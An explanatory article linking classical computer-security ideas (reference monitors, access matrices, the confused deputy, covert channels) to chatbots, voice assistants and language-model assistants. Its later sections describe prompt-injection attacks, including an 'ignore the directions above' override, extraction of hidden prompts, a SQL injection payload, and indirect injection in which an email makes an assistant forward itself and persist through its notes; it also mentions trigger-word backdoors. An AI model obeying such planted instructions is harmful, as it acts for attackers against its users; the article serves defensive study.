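# Classical computer security and the security of conversational AI

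## The concepts from computer security and from dialogue systems

Computer security is the study of how to control who may use or change a computer and the information in it. The field developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when many people began to share one machine and its operators needed to keep users' files separate. Conversational AI refers to programs that people operate by speaking or typing in ordinary language. Examples include telephone booking lines, customer-service chatbots, voice assistants and, since 2022, assistants that run on a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a given text.

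Conversational programs usually perform actions as well as talk. An assistant that can open the payroll database or send mail has the same powers as any other program with those permissions, so someone must decide who may use those powers and for what. Security researchers developed most of the vocabulary for that question between 1971 and 1988, when they were thinking about operating systems whose users typed commands and ran programs.

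### Checking every request

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same computers, for users who did not all hold the same clearance. Until then its main protection had been a barrier around the whole installation, and everyone inside it was cleared for everything on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. The panel was worried about malicious users who have legitimate accounts and write programs to get at other people's data. The barrier does not protect against these users because they are already inside it.

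The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a subject to use an object. Subjects are users and the programs that run on their behalf, and objects are what they use, such as files, devices, memory and other programs. Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must run on every request, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise there is no way to know that it meets the first two requirements.

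Anderson showed how hard these conditions are to meet on a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own stretch of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not run on every request. The supervisor itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and test teams had already broken into it several times. Security engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the components that must work correctly for the policy to hold, including the reference monitor and everything it relies on.

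A monitor needs a policy to apply. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) had given the policy its standard form, the access matrix (or access-control matrix). It has a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing to protect, and the cell where they meet lists the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write". Most cells in a real system are empty, so systems rarely store the whole table. Some store it by row, giving each program a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that name an object and entitle the holder to use it. Others store it by column, attaching to each file an access control list of the parties that may use it. The matrix also covers changes to itself. A party with "owner" access to a file can add permissions for others, so checking whether a user can reach a file also requires checking whether that user can change the relevant permissions.

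All of this depends on knowing who is making a request. Lampson illustrated this with an imaginary system in which programs only exchange messages. If program number 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot change it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the party behind a request a principal, meaning the entity to which a system grants authority and which is accountable for how it uses that authority. Anderson's monitor relies on another mechanism to authenticate every user (verify that they are who they claim to be) and to protect the lines over which they communicate.

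A matrix with one row per person becomes unmanageable in a large organisation. With role-based access control, which spread in the 1990s, administrators attach permissions to a role such as "nurse" or "auditor" and then assign people to roles, so a change of job requires only one change of assignment. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier described something similar in an example about an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list, but only for flights he is responsible for. The airline keeps that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. A role alone cannot define the boarding agent's permission, because it depends on both his job and his relation to a particular flight.

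### The design principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is best known for its eight design principles. They offered these principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They described the principles as warnings more than absolute rules, and said that a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or a break-in and leaves fewer programs to investigate after a misuse. The military rule of "need to know" is an example.

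Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that every request be checked, applied to the whole system, including start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder inferred that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing an earlier check's result to save time, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

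Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel, suggested the principle in 1965. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets a rule that grants access, a legitimate user soon complains. If the system instead allowed access by default, a forgotten rule that forbids access would let people in, and normal use might never reveal the error.

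The other five need less explanation:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the protection machinery small and simple, so that people can inspect it line by line.
- Open design: let security rest on keys and passwords, which are easy to guard and replace, and never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys in different hands, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes.
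- Least common mechanism: keep to a minimum the machinery that all users share, since each shared part is a possible path for information between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

The profession later added other concepts to these. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) names defence in depth as the most prominent addition, which means layering different safeguards so that when one fails, another is still in place.

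Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that the principles of least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Complete mediation probably struggled partly because checking every access takes time, so designers are strongly tempted to reuse the results of earlier checks.

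### Hardy's compiler

A program can pass every permission check and still do harm on behalf of the wrong person. The standard case comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it a nearly true story, and it happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote to a file in SYSX to record which language features people used, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened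 the file because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong, although nobody had changed it, when the staff added the licence.

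He attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user gave it his authority by running it, and the licence gave it Tymshare's. It needed Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which authority a given request relied on. The term "confused deputy" has since meant a program with privileges that someone induces it to use for a person who lacks them.

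Least privilege alone does not solve this problem. If Tymshare had narrowed the licence to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file for his debugging output. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using. This worked for the compiler, but other applications turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for his output file instead of a filename, so he cannot direct the compiler to a file that he has no right to write to himself. Hardy's diagnosis does not depend on this remedy, in which he had a stake because his company, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities.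 The most widely used operating systems have kept access lists.

### What happens after access

An access matrix specifies who may open a file but doesn't control what the reader does with the contents afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a taxpayer who gives his income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists.

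*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns a security class to every file, variable and user, and defines which classes may flow into which. The simplest example has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and its only rule is that confidential information may not flow into an unconfidential object. A richer example covers medical, financial and criminal records, where data that mixes medical and financial facts may flow only into objects whose class includes both. When a program combines several inputs, the result takes the least restrictive class into which all of them may flow. A finite set of classes forms a lattice if it has a lowest member and such a combined class for every pair. Under this scheme, which security engineers call information-flow control, the restriction travels with the information, so even a copy of a copy of a medical record keeps the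 medical class.

Denning expressly left out one kind of flow, which Lampson had described three years earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on his confidential data. Wrong answers from the service would leave the customer with evidence, but if it passes his data to its owner, he will probably never find out. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot pass on the data. Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the data to get out. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the bill. It can open and close a file in a pattern, while a second program repeatedly tests whether the file is busy and so receives the data bit by bit. It can also vary how heavily it uses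 the processor and disk, and a program running alongside can measure the slowdown.

Lampson called a path like the last one, which nobody intended to carry information, a covert channel. He proposed letting the customer fix in advance what goes into each channel, for example by agreeing the bill beforehand, and having the supervisor slow the program down or add spurious disk traffic until its behaviour matches what the customer specified. He conceded that this could add a lot of overhead and that a customer might prefer to limit how much can leak. Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system can close the other channels with little overhead, but can close covert ones only with an unreasonable loss of performance. A related term, side channel, means an observable by-product, such as response time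 or packet size, that unintentionally reveals information.

### How a dialogue system works

Builders of dialogue systems started with a different problem, which is that people phrase the same request in many ways and seldom give the program everything it needs at once. Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, note that dialogue systems differ from typical web services in accepting unrestricted natural language, and from other AI systems in holding conversations over several turns. The classical design handles both with a pipeline of components. Language understanding turns the user's words into a structured form. The next component updates the dialogue state, the record of what the user and the system have said, asked for and established so far. Another chooses the system's next action, and a generator puts that action into words. Spoken systems add speech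 recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end. Many systems use a single component, the dialogue manager, to update the state and choose the action.

The structured form usually consists of an intent and some slots. The intent is what the user wants, chosen from a fixed list that the developers write beforehand. The slots are the details that the intent requires.

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant with three functions: looking up a salary, searching documents and sending a message. A manager types "What does Martin make?" The language understanding component has to recognise that "make" is about pay, and it produces the intent *look up salary* with the slot *employee* set to "Martin". The dialogue manager records both in the dialogue state and searches the staff directory, where it finds two Martins. Because the slot doesn't have a single value yet, the dialogue manager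 selects a question as its next action. The generator then words the question: "Do you mean Martin Weber in accounts or Martin Lindqvist in sales?"

She types "accounts". On its own, the word could equally be the start of a document search. But the dialogue state contains an open question about which Martin she means, so the dialogue manager sets the slot to Martin Weber. The form is now complete, so the dialogue manager calls the salary function, gets back 54,000, and selects the action of reporting a salary. The generator inserts the name and the number into a prepared sentence.

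Nakano and colleagues point out that each component in such a pipeline has one job and exchanges little with its neighbours, so developers can replace one and keep the rest. The fixed list of intents is at least as useful for security, because the system can do only what its developers put on the list. In 1972 Anderson noticed the same thing about database query systems. He thought a secure one was feasible even on the machines of his time if its builders were trustworthy and its users could only run queries, not write their own programs.

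### A language model with tools

In many newer assistants, a language model does the work of the whole pipeline. Before each reply, the model reads its context window, a text that contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or results the software has fetched. The developer's instructions describe each function, or tool, and the details it needs. The model then continues the text. If it writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to use, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. If it writes ordinary text, the software shows that text to the user.

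Given the same question about Martin, the model may first call the document search to get a staff list, find two Martins in it, and ask the manager which one she means. When she answers "accounts", the earlier exchange is still in the context window, and the model writes a call to the salary function for Martin Weber. The software returns 54,000 and the model writes the answer. A tool call holds much the same information as an intent with its slots, and the payroll database can receive identical requests from the two designs.

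Pipelines and language models differ in what comes before the call. The developers of a pipeline write or train each step separately, and they can inspect the dialogue state to see which value each slot has. With a language model, the state is largely the text itself, and the text the model writes next determines the action. In return, users can combine tasks in ways that no developer planned. For example, a manager can ask the assistant to find the current travel policy, shorten it to five lines and send it to everyone travelling in May.

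The natural place for a reference monitor is therefore between the tool call and the function. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, puts it there and treats the model as an operating system treats any program. The model may request anything, and a separate component in the trusted computing base permits or rejects each request before it is carried out. The model is outside that base, so the security policy has to hold whatever the model writes.

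### The workplace assistant and its access matrix

The company with the two Martins has to decide what its assistant may do and for whom. The principals that matter are ordinary employees, managers, and outsiders who exchange e-mail with the staff, such as suppliers.

| | Look up a salary | Search documents | Send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Own salary | Documents open to all staff; own files and mailbox | To anyone, in own name |
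| Manager | Own salary and those of direct reports | As an employee, plus the team's personnel files | To anyone, in own name |
| Outside correspondent | No | No | No |

The rows are roles, but as with the airline's boarding agent, a role alone is not enough to determine access. If it were, every manager could read every salary in the company. The monitor also has to check who reports to whom, and in Lampson's strict form of the matrix each salary record would have its own column.

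Complete mediation requires the monitor to consult the matrix at every tool call. If Martin Weber moves to another team on Monday, his former manager's request on Tuesday must fail, even in a conversation she began the week before. Least privilege would also withhold the salary function from a conversation about travel policy. The outside correspondent's row shows refusal by default, since the company has granted him no rights. He can still e-mail employees, however, and a document search of their mailboxes can bring his words into the context window.

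The table already shows two of the older problems. A manager may look up Martin's salary and may send a message to anyone. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they allow a message that tells a supplier what Martin earns. To prevent this, the company needs a rule about information flows, of the kind Denning described. The other problem concerns the assistant's own permissions. Because any employee may ask about his own pay, the assistant must be able to access every salary record. It has one authority from the company and another from the person it is serving. If the payroll database receives only the assistant's identity, the assistant cannot show which authority a request relies on, which was also the problem with Hardy's compiler.

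A reference monitor keeps a record of principals and permissions and, in Denning's model, of the class of information each object holds, and uses it to decide whether to allow the next request. A dialogue manager likewise keeps a record of what the user has asked for and supplied, and uses it to choose the next action. A dialogue designer would let the salary lookup run once the system has identified which employee the user means, whereas a security engineer would require the system to have established that the user is entitled to the answer. In a scripted assistant, a programmer can write both conditions into a single rule: look up the salary if the *employee* slot has a value and the person asking is that employee or that employee's manager.

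## Scripted chatbots and voice assistants: permissions enforced by the dialogue manager, 1977–2022

Programs that hold a conversation to fill in a form go back to 1977. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the design to GUS, a travel-planning system that represented the user's task as a frame, a set of slots to fill. Users can phrase a request however they like, but their words can only select a frame (or, in later systems, an intent) and put values into its slots.

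Scripted dialogue suits access control well because the developers write every action in advance, usually as a state machine, which is a list of the situations a conversation can be in (states) and the moves between them (transitions). A security engineer can attach a condition to each move. Nakano and colleagues explain that dialogue systems are hard to test because the input is unrestricted and a conversation runs over many turns, but a tester checking only the permissions can skip the language and try each role with each intent. For a shop chatbot with three roles and four intents, that makes twelve combinations.

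Slot values need more care, because a slot can hold text that the user wrote. If the program inserts that text directly into a database command, a malicious user can write a value that changes the command. This attack is called SQL injection, and it is also a risk with ordinary web forms. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web-based Chatbots* (Waheed, Ikram and colleagues, 2022) cites a preliminary test that looked for this flaw in one open-source chatbot and did not find it.

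### A policy language for chatbots

Chatbot platforms gave developers little help with permissions. In *Modeling and enforcing access control policies in conversational user interfaces*, Planas, Martínez and colleagues (2023) looked at Google's Dialogflow, Amazon Lex and IBM's Watson Assistant and found that their access controls mostly governed who could edit a bot. For a bot's users, developers could at most require a login. They had to code any finer rules by hand, such as letting managers ask questions that other staff could not.

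Planas and colleagues begin with a scenario in which a human-resources bot on a company intranet discloses salaries to someone not authorized to see them. Their framework applies role-based access control to chatbots and expands a proposal from the year before, *Towards Access Control Models for Conversational User Interfaces* (2022). Developers write the policy in a small dedicated language, separately from the bot's script, and software translates it into rules that the bot checks while running.

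Each rule begins with the word GRANT and names an action, a role and a resource. The resources are the parts of the bot itself, and each kind has its own action:

- A role may *match* an intent, which means that the bot accepts this kind of request from people in that role.
- A role may *reach* a state, whichever way the conversation leads there.
- A role may *navigate* a transition, which lets the developer prescribe the path as well as the destination.

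The paper's worked example is a shop bot that serves anonymous visitors, registered customers and employees. Visitors and customers may both match the intent that asks for product details, but visitors can only reach a state that gives basic details, while customers reach one that gives the full description. Only employees may match the intent that updates the catalogue, since a customer with that permission could lower a price before buying.

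Rules in this language can only grant permissions. The bot refuses anything that no rule covers, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. For convenience, a developer can also grant a role everything except a few listed items, and the software expands this into one rule for each remaining part of the bot. The shop's registered customers get their permissions this way. This is risky because if a developer later adds an intent meant for staff and forgets to list it as an exception, the next expansion will give it to every registered customer.

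A rule can constrain the user's location, the time, the device or the slot values, and developers can write other conditions in a general constraint language. The policy editor catches some mistakes, such as an exception that refers to a part the bot lacks. Planas and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can pass such checks and still be wrong.

### Where the check runs

The framework follows the reference monitor design but splits the monitor into an enforcement point, which intercepts the request, and a decision point, which checks it against the rules and returns a decision. Planas and colleagues describe two places for the enforcement point.

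The main version puts the permission check in the bot's script. It uses Xatkit, the researchers' own chatbot framework, and Casbin, an open-source library that evaluates access rules. The developer adds a condition to each transition between the bot's states. When someone asks to update the catalogue, the script passes the person's role, the intent and the action "match" to Casbin. If Casbin allows the request, the bot moves to the state for updating the catalogue. Otherwise it moves to a state where it tells the user she lacks permission.

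This version works on closed commercial platforms, where developers can write the script but cannot change the engine that runs it. The drawback is that developers can intervene only at transitions, so they have to turn every rule about an intent or a state into conditions on the transitions around it, and forgetting one condition leaves a way around the rule. Planas and colleagues criticise web applications for the same weakness, where developers often have to attach a check to every link that leads to a protected page. They suggest that a program could insert the transition conditions automatically.

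The engine can check permissions instead. Before the language understanding component interprets a message, the engine lists the intents that are possible from the current state, removes those the user's role does not permit, and passes the rest to that component. Developers don't write the checks themselves, so they can't forget one. Planas and colleagues knew of no engine that worked like this and were building one in an experimental branch of Xatkit.

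The two versions also differ in what a refused user learns. A message about missing permission confirms that the function exists, whereas an engine that filters the intents fails to recognise the request. *ACConv*, an access-control model for web services that hold long exchanges with other programs, is meant to address the same concern by showing each client only the parts of the policy that bear on its own interactions. However, when the right intent has been filtered out, the language understanding component has to choose among the others and may mistake a forbidden question for a permitted one.

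Planas and colleagues support their framework with a working implementation and a comparison of what their language and earlier languages can express. They do not report a trial in which anyone tried to bypass the checks.

### The salary request under these rules

The human-resources bot stays a scenario in the paper, but the company with the two Martins could write its salary policy in the same language. The core of it would be three rules (the full policy would also cover the other states and the transitions):

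```
GRANT Match to employee on Assistant.LookUpSalary;
GRANT Reach to employee on Assistant.ReportSalary
      (withConstraint: OwnRecord);
GRANT Reach to manager on Assistant.ReportSalary
      (withConstraint: DirectReport);
```

The manager role inherits the employee role's permissions. OwnRecord is true if the *employee* slot names the person asking, and DirectReport is true if the slot names someone who reports to that person.

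The manager has logged in, so the session contains her identity and role. When she asks what Martin earns, the first rule lets her match the intent *look up salary*. The bot asks which Martin she means, she answers "accounts", and the slot then holds Martin Weber. Before the bot moves to the state that reports a salary, the enforcement point sends her identity, her role and the slot's value to the decision point. Martin Weber reports to her, so DirectReport holds, and the bot calls the payroll database and gives her the figure. If she had answered "sales", the slot would hold Martin Lindqvist, who works for someone else. Neither constraint would hold, and the bot would refuse without calling the database.

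When she asked her question, "Martin" did not identify one person, so nobody could yet say whether she was entitled to the answer. A check on the intent alone would have had to let the request through. The decisive check therefore has to come after the dialogue manager has resolved the slot and before it calls the function.

The implementation also cannot check the relation between the manager and Martin by itself, because the Casbin rules it generates contain a role, a resource and an action, but have no field for a constraint. Planas and colleagues warn that the choice of library may limit which conditions a developer can use. The company would have to write its own code to make the comparison with the staff directory.

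If the payroll database receives only the assistant's identity, it will return any salary the assistant requests, so the condition in the script is the only barrier to unauthorized access. The script, the chatbot engine, Casbin and the login system are then all part of the trusted computing base. This arrangement meets the first of Anderson's three requirements, resistance to tampering, fairly well, because nothing a user types can rewrite a rule. The check always runs only if the developer has covered every transition. The rules are short enough to read in a few minutes, but the engine that applies them is a large program.

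### Can ordinary developers write such policies?

A policy language helps only if people who build chatbots can use it. Some evidence that they can comes from dFlow, an open-source language for building virtual assistants with little code. *dFlow* (Malamas et al., 2023) reports that more than 200 junior software developers tried the original version and that the feedback was positive. In 2025 an extension added role-based access control, again keeping the access rules separate from the rest of the assistant's logic. At a workshop, 182 developers used the extension to build 1,185 dialogue flows.

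These numbers are good evidence that developers can learn the notation quickly and produce flows that contain access rules. This ease matters because developers tend to leave out protection that is tedious to write, and psychological acceptability was one of the 1975 principles. But a count of flows cannot show that the rules granted the right permissions or would stop someone trying to get around them. A workshop also ends before the hard part of administration, which is updating roles as employees change jobs.

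### Threats beyond the permission check

A check in the dialogue manager stops a user who asks for more than their role allows, but by 2020 researchers had described many other kinds of attack. In *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, Ye and Li (2020) sorted attacks by the part of the system they target: the client that the user talks to, the communication network, the module that produces responses, and the database that stores message histories, photos and preferences.

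Several of the client attacks exploit permissions that are too broad. Ye and Li describe a home-monitoring app that can switch off security cameras. A malicious developer could wait until the owner leaves and then switch them off for a burglar. Their first remedy is least privilege. They also describe ContexIoT, a program that asks the owner to approve a sensitive action in circumstances he has not authorised before, such as opening the windows while he is asleep.

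On the network, an attacker can read or replace messages, or flood the server with traffic. Encrypting and authenticating the connection is the standard defense against interception, although an eavesdropper can still infer from packet sizes which command a user spoke. Ye and Li added that many chatbots did not use these protections.

Waheed and colleagues measured part of this two years later. They sent an automated browser through the million most popular websites in Amazon's ranking and found 13,515 that used one of five chat products: Drift, LiveChat, Hubspot, Tidio or Intercom. They reported that 850 of these transferred users' chats in plain text. They inferred this by requesting each site over HTTP, the unencrypted web protocol, and counting it as insecure if it did not redirect the browser to the encrypted version. This shows that the page around the chat window was unencrypted, but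 the window itself usually loads from elsewhere, and its traffic may have had its own encryption. The finding is still serious, because an attacker who can alter an unencrypted page can replace the chat window with his own. The problem was more common on less popular sites, affecting 14.88% of the chatbot sites in the lower half of the ranking and 4.2% in the upper half.

All of these weaknesses have well-known remedies that don't depend on language. The attacks on the response module are different. Ye and Li describe researchers who trained a program to find an input that would produce a reply they wanted. Ye and Li also warn that a developer may download a ready-made language model that behaves normally until certain trigger words appear.

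### Names that sound alike

Voice assistants raised the further problem of how a user can be sure which program is answering. Amazon lets other companies offer applications, called skills, for its assistant Alexa, and a user starts one by saying its name. Until April 2017 users had to enable a skill first, much as they install an app on a phone, but since then saying the name has been enough.

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, studied what happens when Alexa mishears a skill's name. They played it recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers, 50 times each, and it transcribed 68.9% correctly. Most of the errors varied, but Alexa misheard 24 words more than half the time and usually in the same way, such as "coal" as "call". An attacker can exploit such an error by registering a skill under the word Alexa hears, so that it opens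 when people ask for a different skill.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues used half of the speakers to find predictable errors and built 27 pairs of skills, each with a target and an impostor. They then played the other speakers' requests for the targets. The impostor opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. It opened on every attempt for "coal" and "call", but on only 3.1% of attempts for "main" and "Maine". An attacker could, to some extent, target speakers from one region or of one gender, because certain errors were more frequent among them.

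For ethical reasons, the researchers ran the attack only in a developer environment, not in the public store, so its success rate against real customers is unknown. In the store they found 381 pairs of skills with names that Alexa might confuse, though none of the pairs was clearly deliberate. One user of "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, complained in a review that it told him about fish with fangs, apparently because Alexa had opened "Fish Geek".

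A permission check inside the intended skill cannot help here, because the request never reaches that skill. The fault is in the step that matches a spoken name to a program. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) adds that users are unlikely to notice, because the coloured light on an Echo speaker shows the device's state but not which skill is running. A malicious skill can also pretend to hand over to another one, or say "goodbye" and keep listening. Ye and Li cite a study of 156 users in which almost half had tried to switch skills mid-interaction and 78% did not use the light to check that a skill had ended.

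Kumar and colleagues proposed that Amazon compare the pronunciation of each new skill name with those already registered. This check would happen only at registration, however, and *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), an analysis of 90,194 skills, found that developers could publish under any company name and change the code on their own servers after Amazon had approved the skill. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against relying on the result of an earlier check for similar reasons. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence with data from 116 users. The defence secured 90.83% of the skills that a user would need but wrongly accepted about a fifth of those it should have rejected.

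### Misread requests, unknown speakers and generated replies

The dialogue manager applies its rules to the intent that the language understanding component returns, which may not be what the user meant. If an employee who is allowed to send messages asks to *find* a message and the component returns *send a message*, the check passes. A misread request still cannot exceed the permissions of the person who made it, which limits the damage. The usual precaution is to ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo. The framework by Planas and colleagues also records the component's confidence score for each match, so a developer could refuse uncertain matches for sensitive intents.

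An error about who is speaking is worse, because it gives one person the permissions of another. Planas and colleagues take the user's role as given. That is reasonable for a typed chatbot behind a company login, because the session supplies an identity that the user cannot change by typing, much like the sender's number in Lampson's imaginary message system. But a microphone picks up anyone in the room, and Qian and colleagues (2018) describe the voice channel of Alexa and Google Assistant as lacking proper authentication. The attacker need not be present. Ye and Li note that he can play a recording, speak through another infected device, or hide a command in a song so that people hear only the music. One defence they cite uses disturbances in the home's Wi-Fi signal to detect whether a person is nearby, but it does not identify who it is. Recognising the owner's voice would not be enough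 either, unless the system could also distinguish live speech from a recording. If the manager keeps a voice assistant on her desk and it treats every speaker as her, a visitor's question about Martin Weber's salary will satisfy every rule in the salary policy.

The rules also depend on scripted replies. In a prepared sentence about a salary, the number can only come from a function call that the bot has already checked, whereas a generator that composes its own text can use anything in its input. Suppose the manager's assistant fetches her team's personnel files for a permitted document search and then summarizes them. If an outdated file still includes Martin Lindqvist, who has moved to another manager's team, his salary may appear in the summary. The assistant has not matched the salary intent or entered the state that reports a salary, so the rules protecting that intent and state never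 apply.

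## Language models mix instructions with data, 2022–2023

In the scripted salary assistant, the manager's words could fill a slot but never become part of the program. Developers instruct a language model in text, which the model reads together with whatever anyone else has written.

Suppose the manager asks the company's new assistant to summarise this week's messages from suppliers. The assistant searches her mailbox, and its context window then holds the company's instructions, her request and the four e-mails it found. The software cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model as one sequence. The company, the manager and four outsiders have each written part of that sequence, and any part can affect what the model writes next.

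Current chat software puts tags around each part of the model's input to mark where it came from. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), these tags are meant to convey a ranking in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat content from tools as information, never as commands. An operating system would enforce such a ranking from outside the program, but chat software relies on the model itself to follow it. The paper found that models infer who wrote a passage more from how it sounds than from its tag.

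### The naming of prompt injection

In 2022, developers who built products on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, usually wrote an instruction, added the user's text to the end and sent both as a single string, the prompt. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of user text overriding the instruction. In one, the instruction asked for a translation from English to French, but the text to be translated told the model to ignore the directions above and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and that it must not follow them.

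A day later, the programmer Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He considered it a security flaw because people were already building software in this way. He also showed that an attacker could use it to read a developer's hidden instructions. When the text to be translated included a request for a copy of the full prompt, GPT-3 produced one, partly in Spanish.

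Others had found the flaw earlier. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events and attributes the report to Jon Cefalu. Preamble also claims, in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, that in those early days it designed a remedy that divides the model's input into "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens.

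### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, the attack in which a user's text changes a database command. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a programmer at the company with the two Martins builds the salary query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT salary FROM payroll WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the name is Martin Weber, the database receives this:

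```
SELECT salary FROM payroll WHERE name = 'Martin Weber'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. But whoever supplies the name can type quotation marks too. Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` produces a different command:

```
SELECT salary FROM payroll WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark he typed ends the name early, and the rest of his text becomes part of the condition. Since 1 equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every salary in the company. In Willison's own example, the attacker's value adds a second command that deletes a table. The same flaw also causes accidents, because the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien would break the query.

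The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command and the value separately:

```
query = "SELECT salary FROM payroll WHERE name = ?"
run(query, [name])
```

The database works out the structure of the command from the first line, where the question mark holds a place for the value. The name arrives afterwards, so it can't change that structure or run as a command. If someone enters the same text as before, the database looks for an employee whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The company still needs a reference monitor to control who may look up a salary.

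Computer hardware has a similar safeguard. Memory holds a program's instructions and its data in the same form, as numbers. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has made room for, and the processor may run the excess as instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the remedy, in which the operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but never both. Data from outside goes into writable memory, so the processor won't run it. The paper also notes that attackers have found ways around this rule, but it remains a foundation of system security.

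A developer who wants a summary of an e-mail writes something that looks much like the first, unsafe query:

```
prompt = "Summarise this message in one sentence: " + message
```

Willison at first hoped that OpenAI would offer an equivalent of the question mark placeholder in SQL queries, with separate parameters for instructions and data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that attacks placed in the input still worked. Separate parameters do not help if the model later processes both as the same kind of text. In April 2023 Willison added that truly separating the two looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of language models at the time.

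Quotation marks don't help much either. Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks, in a strict data format, and Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that got past this. A database always applies SQL's definition of a quotation mark, but in a prompt the mark is just another token, which the model may or may not treat as a boundary. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) quoted another engineer, known as glyph, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*. Glyph argued that the older repairs don't carry over because they correct mistakes of syntax, and a prompt has no formal syntax. Willison added that however many attacks a developer tries, a user may still think of one that nobody tried, and each new version of the model may interpret the old ones differently.

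### Instructions from outside the conversation

In these early examples, the attacker typed text directly into the product. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues considered attacks by someone other than the user. Search engines and office software were beginning to give language models web pages and emails to read, so an attacker could put instructions where a model was likely to find them. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection and compared it to letting a stranger run code on one's computer.

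They tested it on a mock assistant they built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending e-mail, consulting an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not affect real systems. In one demonstration, an incoming e-mail caused the assistant to forward the same text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it and forward it again. In another, the assistant stored part of the attack in its notes and came under the attacker's control again when it read them in a later session.

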